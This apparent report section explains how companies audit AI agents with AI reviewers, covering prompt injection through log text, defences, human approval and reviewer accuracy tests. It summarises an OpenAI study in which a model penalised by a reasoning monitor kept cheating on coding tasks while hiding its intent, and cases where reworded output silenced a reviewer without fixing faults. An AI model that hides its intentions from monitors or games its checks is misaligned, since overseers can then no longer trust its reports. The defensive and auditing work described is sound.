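The effect lasts longer if a reviewer turns log text into instructions. *Self Improving Agent* is an add-on that saves lessons from an agent's work. An automated security scan on its ClawHub page warns that these lessons can become authoritative in later sessions, and advises reviewing them as changes to the prompt and not copying untrusted text. An automated scan is weak evidence of an actual attack, but the advice is sensible. Segner similarly reports that Warp's team assumes some feedback will be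 wrong and recommends filtering whose feedback counts.

Three defences limit the damage:

- **Treat log text as data.** Keep it in clearly marked fields and tell the reviewer never to follow instructions found there. Where possible, a program should extract fixed values, such as the booking status, so that the agent that writes recommendations sees less free text. Labels alone are unreliable because a model can ignore them.
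- **Restrict tools and credentials.** A reviewer that only needs to read logs shouldn't be able to issue refunds or change permissions. PostHog gives each scout a token limited to one project and, by default, access only to trusted websites.
- **Keep records that the reviewed agent can't alter.** The harness should write them to a separate store under an account the agent can't use. The spoofed tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts show why this matters. The backups need the same separation, or one compromised account could destroy both copies.

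Many teams probably don't test these defences. Huo and colleagues cite research on open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered requirements such as security, privacy, performance and resilience.

The reviewer can also leak private data through its own reports. A ticket that quotes a traveller's passport number shows it to everyone who can read the ticket. PostHog turns reports about its website into public pull requests, so any private data quoted there would be public immediately. The travel company's reviewer should cite a run number and a field, and leave the sensitive text in the restricted log. It also shouldn't have an open connection to the internet while it reads private data and text from strangers, since a hostile stranger could then trick it into sending the data out.

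Jarmak recommends separate access and redaction rules for each field, and records that show whether missing evidence was withheld by policy or never captured. Otherwise, a reviewer might see a blank payment field and conclude that the agent never tried to pay.

### When the complaints stop but the fault remains

Suppose the travel company's reviewer keeps objecting to the sentence "the flight is booked". An engineer changes the agent's instructions so that the agent says "your request has been processed" instead. The reviewer's complaints fall from 40 a week to 5, but the database still shows 48 expired holds, so the change has improved only the agent's wording.

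Training can cause the same problem on a larger scale if it rewards an agent for passing review. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, and penalised it when a monitor found the intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but often stopped revealing its intention, so the monitor flagged it less.

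The models in that experiment are now old, but the result still influences how developers use stated reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI was hiding that reasoning from graders. A grader that can't see the reasoning can't directly reward a model for reasoning that looks innocent. Some indirect pressure may remain, because training on the answers can also change how a model reasons.

Repeated editing can produce a weaker version of the effect without any training. In one of Jarmak's own projects, a change scored 950 out of 1,000 for quality on its sixth automated review, where the threshold was 850. The earlier rounds may have improved the change or fitted it to the reviewer's preferences. As with repeated tests, each extra round also gives a faulty change another chance to pass by luck. That chance is higher if the agent rewrites the change to address each complaint.

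People can also cause a reviewer to report less. When someone dismisses a report with a written reason, PostHog passes that reason to later scout runs for 30 days. If nobody acts on a scout's reports, PostHog warns the team and then pauses the scout after a week, unless someone responds or has opted out. These rules reduce useless reports, but a team that dismisses inconvenient findings would also see fewer such findings.

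The travel company can detect all these cases by comparing the reviewer's complaints with an outcome that the complaints don't influence, such as the database check after the payment deadline. If complaints fall but failed bookings don't, the reviewer has become less informative. The company should also keep some checks out of the editing loop, so that neither the reviewed agent nor the agent that writes its changes can adapt to them.

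### What human approval catches

People catch errors, and they check code more carefully when they know a model wrote it. Jarmak cites a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers were unreliable at recognising machine-written code. When the researchers told them that a model had written the code, they searched and checked more and made better repairs, although their mental workload rose. The study used short fragments, so the benefit may shrink when nearly every change comes from an agent.

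The volume of agent-written changes is a serious problem. Jarmak cites a report that the payments company Stripe produces over 1,300 pull requests a week with agents and still has people review them. The report doesn't measure how carefully they do so. If each review took ten minutes, a figure assumed here for illustration, the reviews would take about 217 hours a week. Sentry had so many agent-written changes that it built another routine to find reviewers for them. The routine asks Seer, the agent that wrote the fix, to identify who knows the code best. That saves time, but the author of a risky change shouldn't choose its only approver.

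A tired approver may read only the summary, and summaries of agents' work leave out most of what the agents did. Aron Lindberg, a professor quoted in IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?* (2026), says placing a person at the end of a highly automated process can feel "pro forma". Jarmak also cites a 2022 comparison of 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers. The comparison concluded that people generally couldn't perform the duties the policies gave them.

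The approval step itself may fail to block a change. Jarmak built a queue that was supposed to stop an agent until a person approved its action, but an audit found that some scripts went ahead when a required component was missing, and that some commands ran without validation. The travel company should test its own approval step in a safe copy of the system by rejecting a change, then switching off each component the step depends on, and checking that the change stays blocked every time.

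The way a company presents a change can also affect how much the approver relies on the AI reviewer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people that Jarmak cites, steps that forced participants to think reduced overreliance on AI, while explanations didn't. The travel company could show the approver the three cited runs and the exact edit, then ask which bookings the edit would affect before revealing the reviewer's recommendation. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for changes that could do real harm. Approvers should also read a few ordinary runs now and then, because they may forget what normal work looks like if they see only unusual cases.

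### Auditing the reviewer

A company can measure the reviewer's accuracy by planting known faults in copies of recorded runs. Each faulty copy needs a matching clean one, as in the tests of Sauron. The faults should include subtle ones, such as a missing payment check or a final state that contradicts the trace. They also need to look natural, because even a simple word classifier can find obvious ones.

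Suppose the reviewer finds 34 of 40 planted faults and wrongly flags 3 of the 40 clean copies. Its detection rate is 85%, with a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 93%. A random sample of ordinary runs would be less informative if faults are rare. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. But planted faults can't include mistakes nobody has thought of, so people should also read some runs the reviewer flagged, to count false alarms, and some it passed, to find failures it missed.

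Repeat reviews measure consistency. The company gives the reviewer the same runs twice, in a different order and without its earlier notes, and compares the verdicts. Simple agreement can be misleading because most runs are fine. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Jarmak gives an example with two sets of verdicts on 100 items. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree on 10. That is 90% agreement, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. Of the 15 items that failed at least once, only 5 failed both times. If these were two reviews of the travel company's runs, about half of the runs flagged in one week might not be flagged on a second reading. High consistency wouldn't prove that the verdicts are right either, since a reviewer that passes every run is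 perfectly consistent.

The audit should also cover the later steps. The company can randomly shuffle the "failed" and "succeeded" labels on a copy of the week's runs and ask the reviewer for failure patterns. Any strong pattern it reports from those labels is spurious. To test the defences against hostile text, the company can add a harmless sentence asking for a favourable verdict to a traveller's message, and check that the verdict stays the same. It can also slip a few plainly bad changes into the approval queue of a test system to see whether the approvers reject them.

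The company should repeat these tests whenever the reviewed agent changes or the reviewer's model, instructions or tools change. It should keep the planted runs and their answers where the reviewer can't read them, and record which version of the reviewer produced each verdict. If a later audit finds that one version missed expired holds, the company can recheck the runs that version approved.
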